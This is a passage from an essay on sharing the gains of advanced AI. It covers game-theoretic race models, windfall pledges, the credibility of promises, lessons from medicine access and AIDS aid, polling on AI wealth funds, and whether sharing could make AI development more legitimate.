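If the leader were more careful, its rival would have a reason to overtake it. To overtake a leader with a safety level of 0.375, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.075. Winning that way is worth about 0.075 to the rival, since its AI would almost certainly cause a disaster. Staying behind is also worth 0.075 (0.2 × 0.375), so the rival has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the rival could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.2, and winning would be worth almost twice as much as staying behind. The leader can be perfectly safe only if its lead is at least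 as large as the enmity.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.8, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give two teams an average disaster risk of 37.5% when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 59% when every team knows all of them. With five teams, the risks are 75% and 79%.

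### What a pledge changes

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. Whoever wins gives away a share of the prize, τ. The effect depends on how the teams feel about the recipients, which the researchers call donation enmity, or d here. If d is 0, a team likes the donation as much as winning the prize itself. If d is 1, the donation is as bad as a disaster. The pledge reduces enmity from e to

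e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

In the two-team example, if both teams promise half the prize to causes they like fairly well, with a donation enmity of 0.2, enmity falls to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.44. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.3 / 0.44, or 0.675, without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls from 62.5% to 32.5%. A pledge of about 68% of the prize would make the leader perfectly safe. The table shows this case and three less favourable ones.

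| What the teams promise | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value of the race to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 62.5% | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Half the prize, to causes they like (d = 0.2) | 0.675 | 32.5% | 0.608 | 0.338 |
| The same, but each team sees only a one in five chance that the winner will pay | 0.408 | 59.2% | 0.400 | 0.106 |
| Half the prize, to causes they like no better than a rival's win (d = 0.8) | 0.450 | 55.0% | 0.270 | 0.090 |
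| Half the prize, to causes they find as bad as a disaster (d = 1) | 0.375 | 62.5% | 0.188 | 0.038 |

In the second row, the leader gives away half of what it wins and still ends up much better off, because it is much more likely to have winnings to share. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, for example because many companies are competing, and that they are often more willing to sign once they know who is ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected a company to lose interest in the Windfall Clause as a windfall came closer. Both could be right, since a company that expects a windfall but no disaster has nothing to gain from making the race safer.

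### When the pledge fails

In the last row of the table, the promise has two effects that cancel out. It halves the difference between winning and losing, so the teams have less to gain from winning, but it also halves what a safe win is worth, so they have less to lose from a disaster. A pledge makes the race safer only if the teams would rather see the money spent as promised than have no money at all.

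This makes the choice of recipients a safety question. Most of the public stakes proposed so far would pay Americans. A Chinese developer, or the Chinese government, may see a fund for American citizens as little better than a win for an American company. The fourth row shows this case, where the risk falls only to 55% and the leader would be better off without the pledge. Funding clinics in poor countries is less likely to offend anyone, which is a reason to share worldwide that doesn't depend on fairness.

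The pledge can also fail if a single company refuses to sign, because in the design that Bova and colleagues prefer, it binds nobody until every competitor has joined. This rule protects a company from giving money away while its rivals keep theirs. But a developer with a large enough lead has no safety reason to join, since in the model its lead already gives it time to be careful.

Finally, the developers have to take the risk of disaster seriously. In the model, every team knows exactly how much danger it creates and expects to lose everything if disaster strikes. Real developers disagree widely about the danger. A company that puts the risk at 1% will see half its profits as a very high price for a small gain in safety.

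### Newer models and an experiment

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models companies as choosing how fast to develop AI, not how careful to be. Three companies each divide their compute between research, safety and customers. Reaching the most advanced AI early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. But each company also has a business that is valuable whoever wins, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys everything.

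In the basic case, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. The companies spend 50% of their compute on research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. If the prize makes up only a quarter of the industry's value, the companies cut research to about 8% of their compute and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%.

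Gan doesn't model a pledge, but the same formula shows how large one would have to be. In the basic case, each of the three companies has other business worth one unit and the prize is worth three, so the total is six. To reduce the prize to a quarter of the total, the winner would have to give two units, or two thirds of the prize, to outsiders, assuming that the companies place no value on the donation. If the winner instead divided the shared money equally among all three companies, half of the prize would be enough. The cheapest way to slow this race would therefore be to share with the other companies, but that would not help a patient in Malawi.

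Sharing the prize also leaves a second cause of racing in place. Each company counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, about a third of the industry's total. If Gan assumes a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, ignoring other companies' losses accounts for more of the extra danger, on average, than the contest for the prize does.

In a third model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W plays much the same role as enmity. If W were zero, racing would bring a country danger and no benefit.

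These models all assume that people calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests language models on the same game, reproduces the rules. In each round a player chooses Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one in five chance of ending after each round. Every Unsafe choice adds to the chance that the player loses everything at the end, including the prize.

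Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people behaved differently at different levels of risk, but the data didn't support a difference. Further analysis found that players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind or their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. This fits the idea that fear of losing drives risk-taking. But the finding is exploratory, and in this game a risky choice endangers only the player who makes it. The experiment also varied the level of risk, not the loser's share, so it doesn't test whether a pledge would calm anyone down.

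### Money, access and know-how

So far, sharing has meant transferring money after the race. Sharing technology during the race is riskier because it can change who can compete. Dennis and colleagues warn that some forms of benefit sharing could make competition more dangerous.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when helping a lagging state catch up makes a race more dangerous. Two states compete for a strategic advantage from a technology that could harm both. Each can deploy what it has now or wait until it understands the technology better. The lagging state stays out of the race if the two are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning. In those cases, helping it catch up brings it into the race and raises the danger to both.

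But sharing know-how reduces the danger if hostility is high and the state behind is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. Such a state will gamble on technology it barely understands, and catching up lets it get the same performance more safely. Whether to share know-how with a rival therefore depends on how desperate and how capable the rival is, both of which are hard to measure from outside. Even sharing safety research can backfire in this model, since a state may respond to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful version of it. Lower hostility, however, never makes the race in the model more dangerous.

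Money can make losing the race less bad without teaching anybody to build AI, so it seems like the safer thing to share, but a recipient can spend it on chips. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find a further problem with paying a rival to stay out. If the leader pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the rival to catch up. The rival can foresee this, so it refuses the deal.

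They argue that sharing know-how can solve this. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, and the follower does no research of its own. The follower makes steady progress but stays the same distance behind. If the leader stops sharing, the follower is still close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep sharing. Both also avoid the accidents that the follower's own research would have caused.

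But the deal only works if the gap between leader and follower is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the follower has to be two discoveries behind. A follower only one discovery behind would rather try to win, and a leader three or more ahead isn't worried enough to share. When the everyday benefits of AI are smaller, a follower that is far enough behind will give up even without a deal.

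Gan considers the most extreme kind of sharing, in which every company publishes its findings at once. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research adds to a danger they all face, so the companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. This depends on complete and immediate publication, because a company that publishes six months late has a six-month lead. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. The result doesn't contradict Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, because in their model states with equal knowledge can still compete to use the technology first.

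A country with hosted access to a rival's best model gets many of the benefits of having built it, so losing the race should matter less. It learns little about how to build one, unless its engineers distil the model. But a government that worries about being cut off may build its own model faster.

### Who would make the winner pay

A promise to share affects the race only by changing what rivals expect, so the third premise matters as much as the size of the pledge. In the two-team example, a promise of half the prize reduces the risk by 30 percentage points if both teams believe it. If they think there is only a one in five chance that the winner will keep it, the promise has the same effect as a fully believed promise of a tenth of the prize, and the risk falls by about three points.

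Bova and colleagues argue that their clause is credible because companies that have signed it would rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. This argument covers only the period before anyone has won. During the race, the leader benefits from the promise because it keeps rivals careful. After the race, the winner no longer gets that benefit but still has to pay. Bova and colleagues assume that it will, though they acknowledge, citing O'Keefe and colleagues, that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

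A government could probably still make a company pay, as long as the government remained stronger than the company. But it would have much less interest in collecting money for a foreign competitor than for its own citizens, where its interest is clear. No court could make a state pay. Other states could normally threaten sanctions or refuse to cooperate on other issues, but a state with a decisive military and economic lead from AI would have little to fear from either.

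The promises already described fared poorly under much milder conditions than winning an AI race. OpenAI removed its profit cap, and the Trump administration refused to pay what its predecessor had pledged to Gavi. Both withdrew their promises because circumstances or leaders had changed, which will surely happen again before anyone builds the kind of AI in these models.

Other promises have held. Merck still gives away its river blindness drug, though doing so costs it few sales, and donors can't easily back out of the bonds that finance vaccines. A developer could bind itself similarly by giving shares to an independent trust now, while nobody knows who will win the race. Rivals could see that the shares had left its control, which would be much more convincing than a pledge of future profits. But a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts could still ignore the trust's rights as a shareholder.

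### Racing for security or status

Even if everyone believed a promise to share the gains, it might not give the losers what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials worry less about lost income than about a winner that could break their codes, disable their weapons or dictate terms to them. A share of the winner's profits wouldn't protect them from that.

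The model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how much difference this makes. Suppose 0.2 of the example's 0.8 enmity comes from lost income and 0.6 from fear of domination. If the winner could fully compensate the loser for lost income at no cost to itself, enmity would fall to 0.6 and the leader's safety would rise to 0.5, which would still leave a 50% chance of disaster.

A frightened state would want something closer to security, such as the right to inspect the leader's data centres, a vote on how the leader's strongest systems are used, or help defending its own networks. The leader may refuse, because these concessions give the other side power as well as reassurance. But their advantage over money is that the leader can provide them before the race is over. A state that already has inspectors in its rival's data centres doesn't have to rely entirely on what the rival will do after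 winning.

Status is harder still to share. If a government wants its country to be first, or a founder wants to be remembered for building the first superhuman AI, a share of the money won't make up for coming second. Nobody knows how much status matters to the people in charge, who have good reason not to say.

### What the vaccine scramble can show

The closest thing to a race in the history of access to medicines was the buying of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021. Many rich governments joined COVAX but kept signing their own contracts. COVAX promised them doses for a fifth of their people, far fewer than they wanted, and they had good reason to doubt that the doses would arrive on time.

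For the second premise, this suggests only that a promised share has to be large compared with what the parties are competing for, or they will accept the promise and keep racing. Anthropic's fund, at 5% of the company's shares, and the Windfall Clause's 1% bracket would both be very small by this standard.

The record on medicines can't show whether sharing makes competitors more careful, because the competition differed from the race in the models. A government that bought too many vaccine doses harmed people in other countries but didn't risk destroying its own. Competition between the drug companies was even less like the models. When Pfizer's vaccine worked, Moderna's staff could get it, the economy Moderna depended on began to recover, and Moderna could still sell its own vaccine. Enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues use the term, was therefore low to begin with.

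Vaccine makers had a reason to hurry, since the first to deliver could expect the largest orders. They still ran large trials because regulators wouldn't have approved a vaccine without them, so a company that skipped its trials would have gained nothing by finishing first. No manufacturer had to trust another's promise to share profits. The medicines record is therefore stronger evidence for a safety rule that binds every competitor than for sharing the proceeds.

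### The pacing proposals of 2026

AI companies began to ask for something like this in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

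On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan expects the race to continue just as fast, because each company still gains just as much by getting ahead, though the audits could make development somewhat safer.

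Gan's figures also suggest that one company can't reduce the risk much alone. If one of the three companies cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same very low level, the risk falls to 6% and the transition takes 69 months instead of 18. Giving two thirds of the prize to outsiders leaves the risk at 48.7%, lower than with one company's restraint but far higher than under the common rule.

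According to Fudenberg and Koh, companies might keep to a slower pace without any rule. In their model, two companies choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at its own rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the companies always race. If it is moderate, they may race or slow down, and if it is high, racing at full speed no longer makes sense for them. The threat that the other company will start racing again can sustain a slowdown, without either having to trust the other to share anything after winning.

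This threat works only if a company notices when its rival speeds up. If a developer can build a stronger model in secret and use it internally for months before releasing it, cheating becomes more attractive and the slowdown is harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other. AI developers release models every few months and can change course, so the newer model of the race is probably the better guide on this point.

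In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Unlike the accord, an American law could bind every developer in the United States, but Chinese developers would need some other reason to slow down.

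Sharing could provide that reason if it took place during the slowdown. The United States might, for example, give Chinese hospitals and laboratories hosted access to strong medical models, or release older research findings, for each month in which inspectors confirmed that Chinese developers had kept to the agreed pace. Each side would risk only a month of cooperation at a time. But if Stafford and Trager are right, such a deal would last only while China could still return to the race, so the United States would have to accept a rival that stays fairly close behind.

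## Could sharing make AI development more legitimate?

A deal to slow AI development would affect billions of people who had no part in making it, and so would a decision to keep racing. Some supporters of benefit sharing hope that a share of the gains would give those people a reason to accept such decisions. Legitimacy is the acceptance, deserved or merely felt, of someone's right to make decisions that bind or affect others. It's easy to run together three different things here:

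- Popularity: people like the company or country.
- Good results: people accept its decisions because their lives improve.
- Authorisation: the people affected had a say in the decisions, directly or through someone they can replace. The decision-maker then has a right to decide even when the results disappoint.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a similar line between government for the people and government by the people.

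Suppose a frontier developer pays every adult on Earth $10,000 a year. The payments arrive on time, extreme poverty nearly disappears, and the company is very popular. But its executives alone decide, without consulting anyone, which professions to automate next, which political questions its models will answer, and whether to train a system they think has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

This developer is popular and gets good results, yet many people would deny that it has the right to take the 2% gamble. Accepting the money doesn't mean agreeing to the risk, because anyone who refused the money would face the same risk. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the related point that a kind master's subjects may live well but are still in the master's power. The developer could give up control of the income by handing it to an independent trust with a legal duty to pay it to everyone.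 That would secure people's share but still give them no say in the developer's decisions.

Not everyone thinks a say is essential. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. People also don't expect a bakery to hold a vote, since its customers can shop elsewhere and the law protects everyone else from its mistakes. The same is largely true of a company that sells a translation app. The case for authorisation gets stronger as a company's decisions affect more people who can't opt out, so it applies more to the gamble than to the app.

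### AIDS aid and the popularity of the United States

Researchers have studied popularity most closely in the case of PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme. In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Wood, Goldsmith and Horiuchi tested whether PEPFAR improved opinion of the United States in recipient countries. They used answers from 2007 to 2010 to a Gallup question about whether people approved of the job performance of US leadership (PRI 2016).

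Simply comparing aid with approval would be misleading, because the United States might send more money to countries where it is unpopular, or reward countries where it is already popular. The researchers therefore first estimated how much PEPFAR money each country would receive from the size of its HIV problem alone. They then compared that estimate with approval, allowing for other influences such as the change from President Bush to President Obama. The method works only if HIV affected opinion of the United States through PEPFAR alone, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

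In *Doing well by doing good* (Devpolicy, 2014), Wood and colleagues simulate how much less popular US leadership would have been without PEPFAR in African countries that received a lot of its money. They call the effect substantial, and think aid improves a donor's popularity when it is targeted, sustained, effective and visible. PEPFAR was deliberately visible, with official guidance on branding.

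A later study, described in Stanford Health Policy's *Foreign Health Aid Bolsters America's 'Soft Power'*, measured the link using 258 surveys of more than 260,000 people in 45 low- and middle-income countries between 2002 and 2016. The probability of a "very favorable" view of the United States was 19 percentage points higher in the places and years with the most American health aid than in those with the least. Each extra $100 million in health aid was associated with a rise of nearly six points. Aid for governance, infrastructure, humanitarian relief and the military showed no such link.

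Constantelos, Diven and Kilburn (2023) are more sceptical in *Can’t Buy Me Love (with Foreign Aid)*. They studied 20 recipient countries under Presidents Obama and Trump, and found that the link between American aid and opinion disappeared once they controlled for people's views of the president. This adjustment may hide part of the effect, since a successful programme could also improve those views. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because Constantelos and colleagues studied aid in general, while the Stanford researchers found a link only for health.

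Giving aid doesn't always raise support for the donor, though. Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021), in *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, examined 38 African countries and found that American aid appeared to raise support for the United States, while Chinese aid didn't raise support for China and may have lowered it.

The aid cuts of 2025 tested whether withdrawing aid makes a country less popular. Median approval of US leadership across more than 130 countries fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, according to Gallup (2026). Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) found that favourable views of the country had dropped by ten points or more in a year in Nigeria and South Africa, both large recipients of AIDS money. But they also dropped that much in Italy and South Korea, which don't depend on American aid, so much of the fall must have other causes. Goldsmith (2026),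 in *Global Public Opinion on US Leadership in 2025*, finds some evidence that the cuts contributed, but only limited evidence that public opinion affects other countries' willingness to cooperate with the United States. A well-liked country may therefore gain less authority than its popularity suggests.

### Trust in drug companies

Drug companies have also used access programmes partly to improve their image, according to *Access to innovative medicines by pharma companies* (2020), an analysis of 44 companies' reports. No study seems to have isolated these programmes' effect on trust, and surveys show little sign of a large one. Gallup (2024) found that, after more than two decades of discounts and donations, 20% of Americans viewed the industry positively and 61% negatively, the worst result of any sector. The positive share rose to 28% a year later.

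Americans are poor judges of access programmes, however, because they pay high prices themselves and rarely see the effects of cheap pills in Malawi. *Factors Associated With Public Trust in Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (Singh, Eisenberg and Sood, 2023) links public distrust to a perception that companies chase profit, and to conduct such as overcharging government programmes and concealing data. Donations abroad don't address these problems.

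Patient groups are friendlier to the industry, which EMARKETER's *US pharma reputation slides among patient groups* attributes partly to industry funding. Endpoints News' *ViiV, Pfizer and Roche lead list for pharma reputation* (2022) reported that in a yearly global survey of these groups, the share rating the industry's reputation as excellent or good rose from 50% to 59% in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination. It presumably rose because the vaccines worked, even though hardly any doses reached low-income countries that year. By the 2023 survey the reputation had slipped again, and 54% of 2,518 groups called companies only fair or poor on access to medicines, according to GlobeNewswire's *Corporate Reputation of Pharma in 2023 2024* (2024).

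Another survey supports this. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* asked some people whether the pandemic had changed their trust in Pfizer, and others about GSK, which had no widely used COVID-19 vaccine. About 33% trusted Pfizer more and 12% trusted it less. For GSK, the figures were 22% and 14%. In both groups, most people's trust hadn't changed. If AI companies are like drug companies, a useful and safe product will probably do more for their reputation than a charitable fund.

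### Who sits on the boards

At a meeting in Denver in 1983, a group of people with AIDS called for seats on the boards of the organisations that served them. The large health organisations founded since 2000 have met this demand to very different degrees. The table shows their long-standing arrangements.

| | Global Fund | Gavi | Medicines Patent Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seats | 20 | 27 | A small board of experts |
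| Recipient governments | 7 | 5 | No reserved seats |
| Charities and affected people | 3 | 1 | No reserved seats |
| Donor governments and foundations | 9 | 6 | No reserved seats |
| Companies | 1 | 2, both for vaccine makers | No reserved seats |
| Others | None with a vote | 13: UN agencies, the World Bank, researchers and independent members | Members serve as individuals |

The Global Fund goes furthest in giving recipients power over decisions. When its board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes on the donors' side and two thirds on the recipients' side. If everyone attends, any four of the ten recipient members can block a proposal. The United States provided nearly half of the money pledged in the fund's first two years, according to *Turning dread into capital*, but it has only one vote. At Gavi, recipient governments and civil society together hold six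 of the 27 votes, so they need allies to block a proposal.

In 2002 the Global Fund's board encouraged countries to buy the cheapest drugs of assured quality, including generics. PEPFAR, which the American government ran alone, was still spending most of its drug money on brand-name drugs in 2005. Recipients' votes on the Global Fund's board may explain part of this difference, but several European donors also favoured generics. Recipients have had much less influence over how much donors give. In 2011 the Global Fund cancelled a whole round of grants because donors hadn't provided enough money.

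The Medicines Patent Pool publishes its licences in full, so campaigners with no formal say in a deal can still see which countries a company has left out and object. But an excluded country has no vote on the deal, and the patent holder can always refuse to sign. If excluded countries could veto licences, the pool might get fewer of them, which would hurt patients in the countries those licences would have covered.

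### Charity in place of entitlement

A board seat gives people some control over a gift, but an entitlement is stronger because the recipient can enforce it. Critics of corporate giving worry that charity replaces entitlements. They argue that the giver stays in charge and can withdraw the gift, and that the gift may weaken demands for binding rules.

South Africa provides examples on both sides. In 2000 the Treatment Action Campaign demanded that Pfizer cut the price of fluconazole or let other companies make it. The drug treats fungal infections that often kill people with AIDS. Pfizer offered to donate it, at first only for patients with one of those infections. The offer helped people who were about to die, and it also let Pfizer keep its patent and its price for everyone else. Even so, the campaigners openly imported a generic from Thailand that October.

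At about the same time, Boehringer Ingelheim offered developing countries free nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth. The South African government restricted it to a few pilot sites. The Treatment Action Campaign sued, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide the drug more widely under the constitutional right to health care. The company had made the drug free, but most of the women who needed it depended on a right they could enforce against their government.

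Donors can also make a gift conditional on accepting their values. In 2005 Brazil turned down about $40 million of American AIDS money because recipients had to condemn prostitution, and Brazil's prevention programme relied on working with sex workers. A poorer country would have found it harder to refuse. Sometimes the giver has a hidden purpose. *Global partnerships in combating tropical diseases* notes that the CIA used a fake vaccination programme in Pakistan in its search for Osama bin Laden, which made people there more suspicious of vaccines and health programmes.

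People could also think less of their own government if foreigners provide what it should, but the evidence from foreign aid is fairly reassuring. Blair and Roessler (2021), in *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy*, used surveys, experiments and behavioural games in Liberia, and survey data from other African countries. They found little sign that American or Chinese aid reduced the perceived legitimacy of the recipient state, and it may have increased it slightly.

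Defenders of imperfect programmes make a strong argument that people would have died waiting for better rules. Only Rwanda has imported drugs under the WTO's 2003 export rule, and it received enough for roughly 20,000 people for a year. By the end of 2008, PEPFAR had provided treatment to two million people. PEPFAR was a gift that Congress could end, and many experts opposed its conditions, but the people it kept alive can still campaign for a better system.

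This reply justifies accepting the gift, but not dropping the demand for rules. AIDS campaigners mostly accepted the gift and kept demanding rules. PEPFAR's pills were cheap partly because India's law had allowed generics, so the charity relied on rules that drug companies had opposed. The danger is greatest when a donor expects a government to give up a law in return for the gift. The reply is weaker for AI, because the need is less urgent and there is more time to argue over terms.

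### Public opinion on AI companies and their wealth

AI companies are making their promises to a distrustful public. In 2026, 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026). In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58% had little or no trust in AI itself.

Sharing the wealth is much more popular. In a June 2026 Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69% said they would support making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund (The Next Web, *Most Americans now say the public should own half*). Support was still 64% when the question mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the idea (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, 2026).

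These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. People readily agree to a single proposal that would benefit them, particularly if the question leaves out its costs. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July survey that let 1,000 adults choose as many as they liked from seven policies. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, which 39.9% chose. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. A tax isn't the same as a transfer of stock, but the gap between the earlier figures and 39.9% suggests that many people who like the general idea wouldn't make it a priority.

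How people want to receive the money also bears on legitimacy. JUST Capital, a research group that surveys Americans about business, found that nearly every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest adults leaned towards public ownership stakes and similar arrangements. Ownership can bring votes as well as money, but whoever runs the fund that holds the stakes would cast those votes. That could be a problem if the government runs it, because about two thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

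Sanders bases his bill on the argument that the public already has a claim to part of AI's proceeds because AI rests on knowledge the public generated, as HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* explains. His proposed fund would be worth roughly $7 trillion, and a 5% yearly dividend would pay each American a little over $1,000. But if the claim comes from having written the books and web pages that models learned from, many of the claimants live outside the United States, which is awkward for a national fund.

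None of these polls shows that sharing would make people more willing to let a company decide how to develop AI. Support for taking half of a company's stock may even reflect distrust. Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of respondents about a company's pledge to share, then asking everyone whether the company should be free to train a much more powerful model without outside approval. If the two groups answered alike, the pledge would at most have improved people's opinion of the company.

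### Reactions to the companies' pledges

In October 2026, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", amid what The National called a "growing AI backlash" (*Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026). The same day's news included Elon Musk's promise to give one share of SpaceX to every child in America.

Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment at a time when, he said, some billionaires were playing down the importance of giving. He recommended supporting existing effective nonprofits and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed success in business had made them wise about philanthropy. He told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that he was hopeful but wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening.

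Buchanan was mainly concerned with results, so a few years of well-chosen grants could satisfy him. Grants wouldn't answer Gary Marcus's complaint that Anthropic was seeking public favour while keeping control, because that complaint is about authorisation. Anthropic could answer it only by giving some of the control to someone else.

### A voice at the United Nations

Poorer countries have asked for a share of AI's benefits and a say in its development. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's summary identified control, accountability and equitable access as prominent concerns. Cheap subscriptions or shared chips could meet the demand for access, but control and accountability require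 some influence over the people who build the models.

Many governments have had almost no say in how AI is governed. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to every member, but neither can give orders to developers. The United States opposes giving them that power. At a Security Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

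Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing can reproduce dependence, and that in health it has rarely reduced imbalances of power. This fairly describes the trade in virus samples, but understates the importance of the votes that recipients hold at the Global Fund. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, as a country with enough leverage to demand better terms. But India's interests may differ from Malawi's, and a government with influence doesn't necessarily use it for its citizens' benefit. An authoritarian government might ask for a model that helps it monitor its citizens.

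### Telling a legitimate scheme from reputation management

A company that cares only about its reputation can still do a lot of good, and its motives are hard to observe. It is easier to check who can overrule it. Suppose Anthropic transferred its fund's shares to an independent trust and copied the Global Fund's voting rule, giving half of the seats to representatives chosen by the recipients. The recipients could then reject a programme that brought good publicity but met no need. The trust could also pay for independent evaluations and publish them even when the findings were unfavourable.

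Choosing the representatives would be harder than in health, because people living with HIV are an identifiable group with their own organisations, while advanced AI may affect everyone. Some seats could go to governments and trade unions, and others to citizens chosen by lot. Developers have consulted the public on a small scale, though they remained free to ignore the results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model, and OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence how AI behaves.

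Even a well-designed trust would give its members a say only in how the money is spent, not in whether the developer takes the 2% gamble. The fund could therefore be legitimate even if the development that pays for it wasn't. A law letting the US government block risky training, as Dario Amodei has proposed, would give American voters some control over that decision. For Kenyans to have a say, they would need a treaty, or at least a Kenyan representative on the body that reviews dangerous models.

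Developers may resist sharing this second kind of power for honest reasons. Outsiders might leak secrets, take months over an urgent decision, or understand the risks less well than the company's own researchers. A developer with these concerns could still accept a review with a fixed deadline, run by vetted experts whom other governments choose and who can delay a release. If it offers billions of dollars but rejects any outside check of that kind, the offer is poor evidence that it wants to share more than money.
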